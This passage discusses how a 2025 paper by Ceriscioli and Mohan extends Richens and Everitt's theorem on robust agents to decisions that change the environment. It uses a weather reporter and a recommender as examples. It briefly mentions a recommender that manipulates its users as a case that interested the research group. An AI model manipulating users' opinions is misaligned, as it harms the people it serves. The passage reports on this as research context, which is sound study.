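Each of these three papers has at least one author from the group, so none shows that the group's ideas can spread without its members. A 2025 paper by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan is better evidence, because neither is listed on the group's slides. They extended Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents, which had covered only decisions that affect nothing in the environment except the agent's utility. The weather reporter meets this condition because its answer does not change the weather, but the recommender does not, because the posts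 it recommends change opinions, which then affect clicks.

That restriction excluded the situations that first interested the group, such as a recommender that manipulates its users. According to Friedl and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly extended the theorem to such cases.
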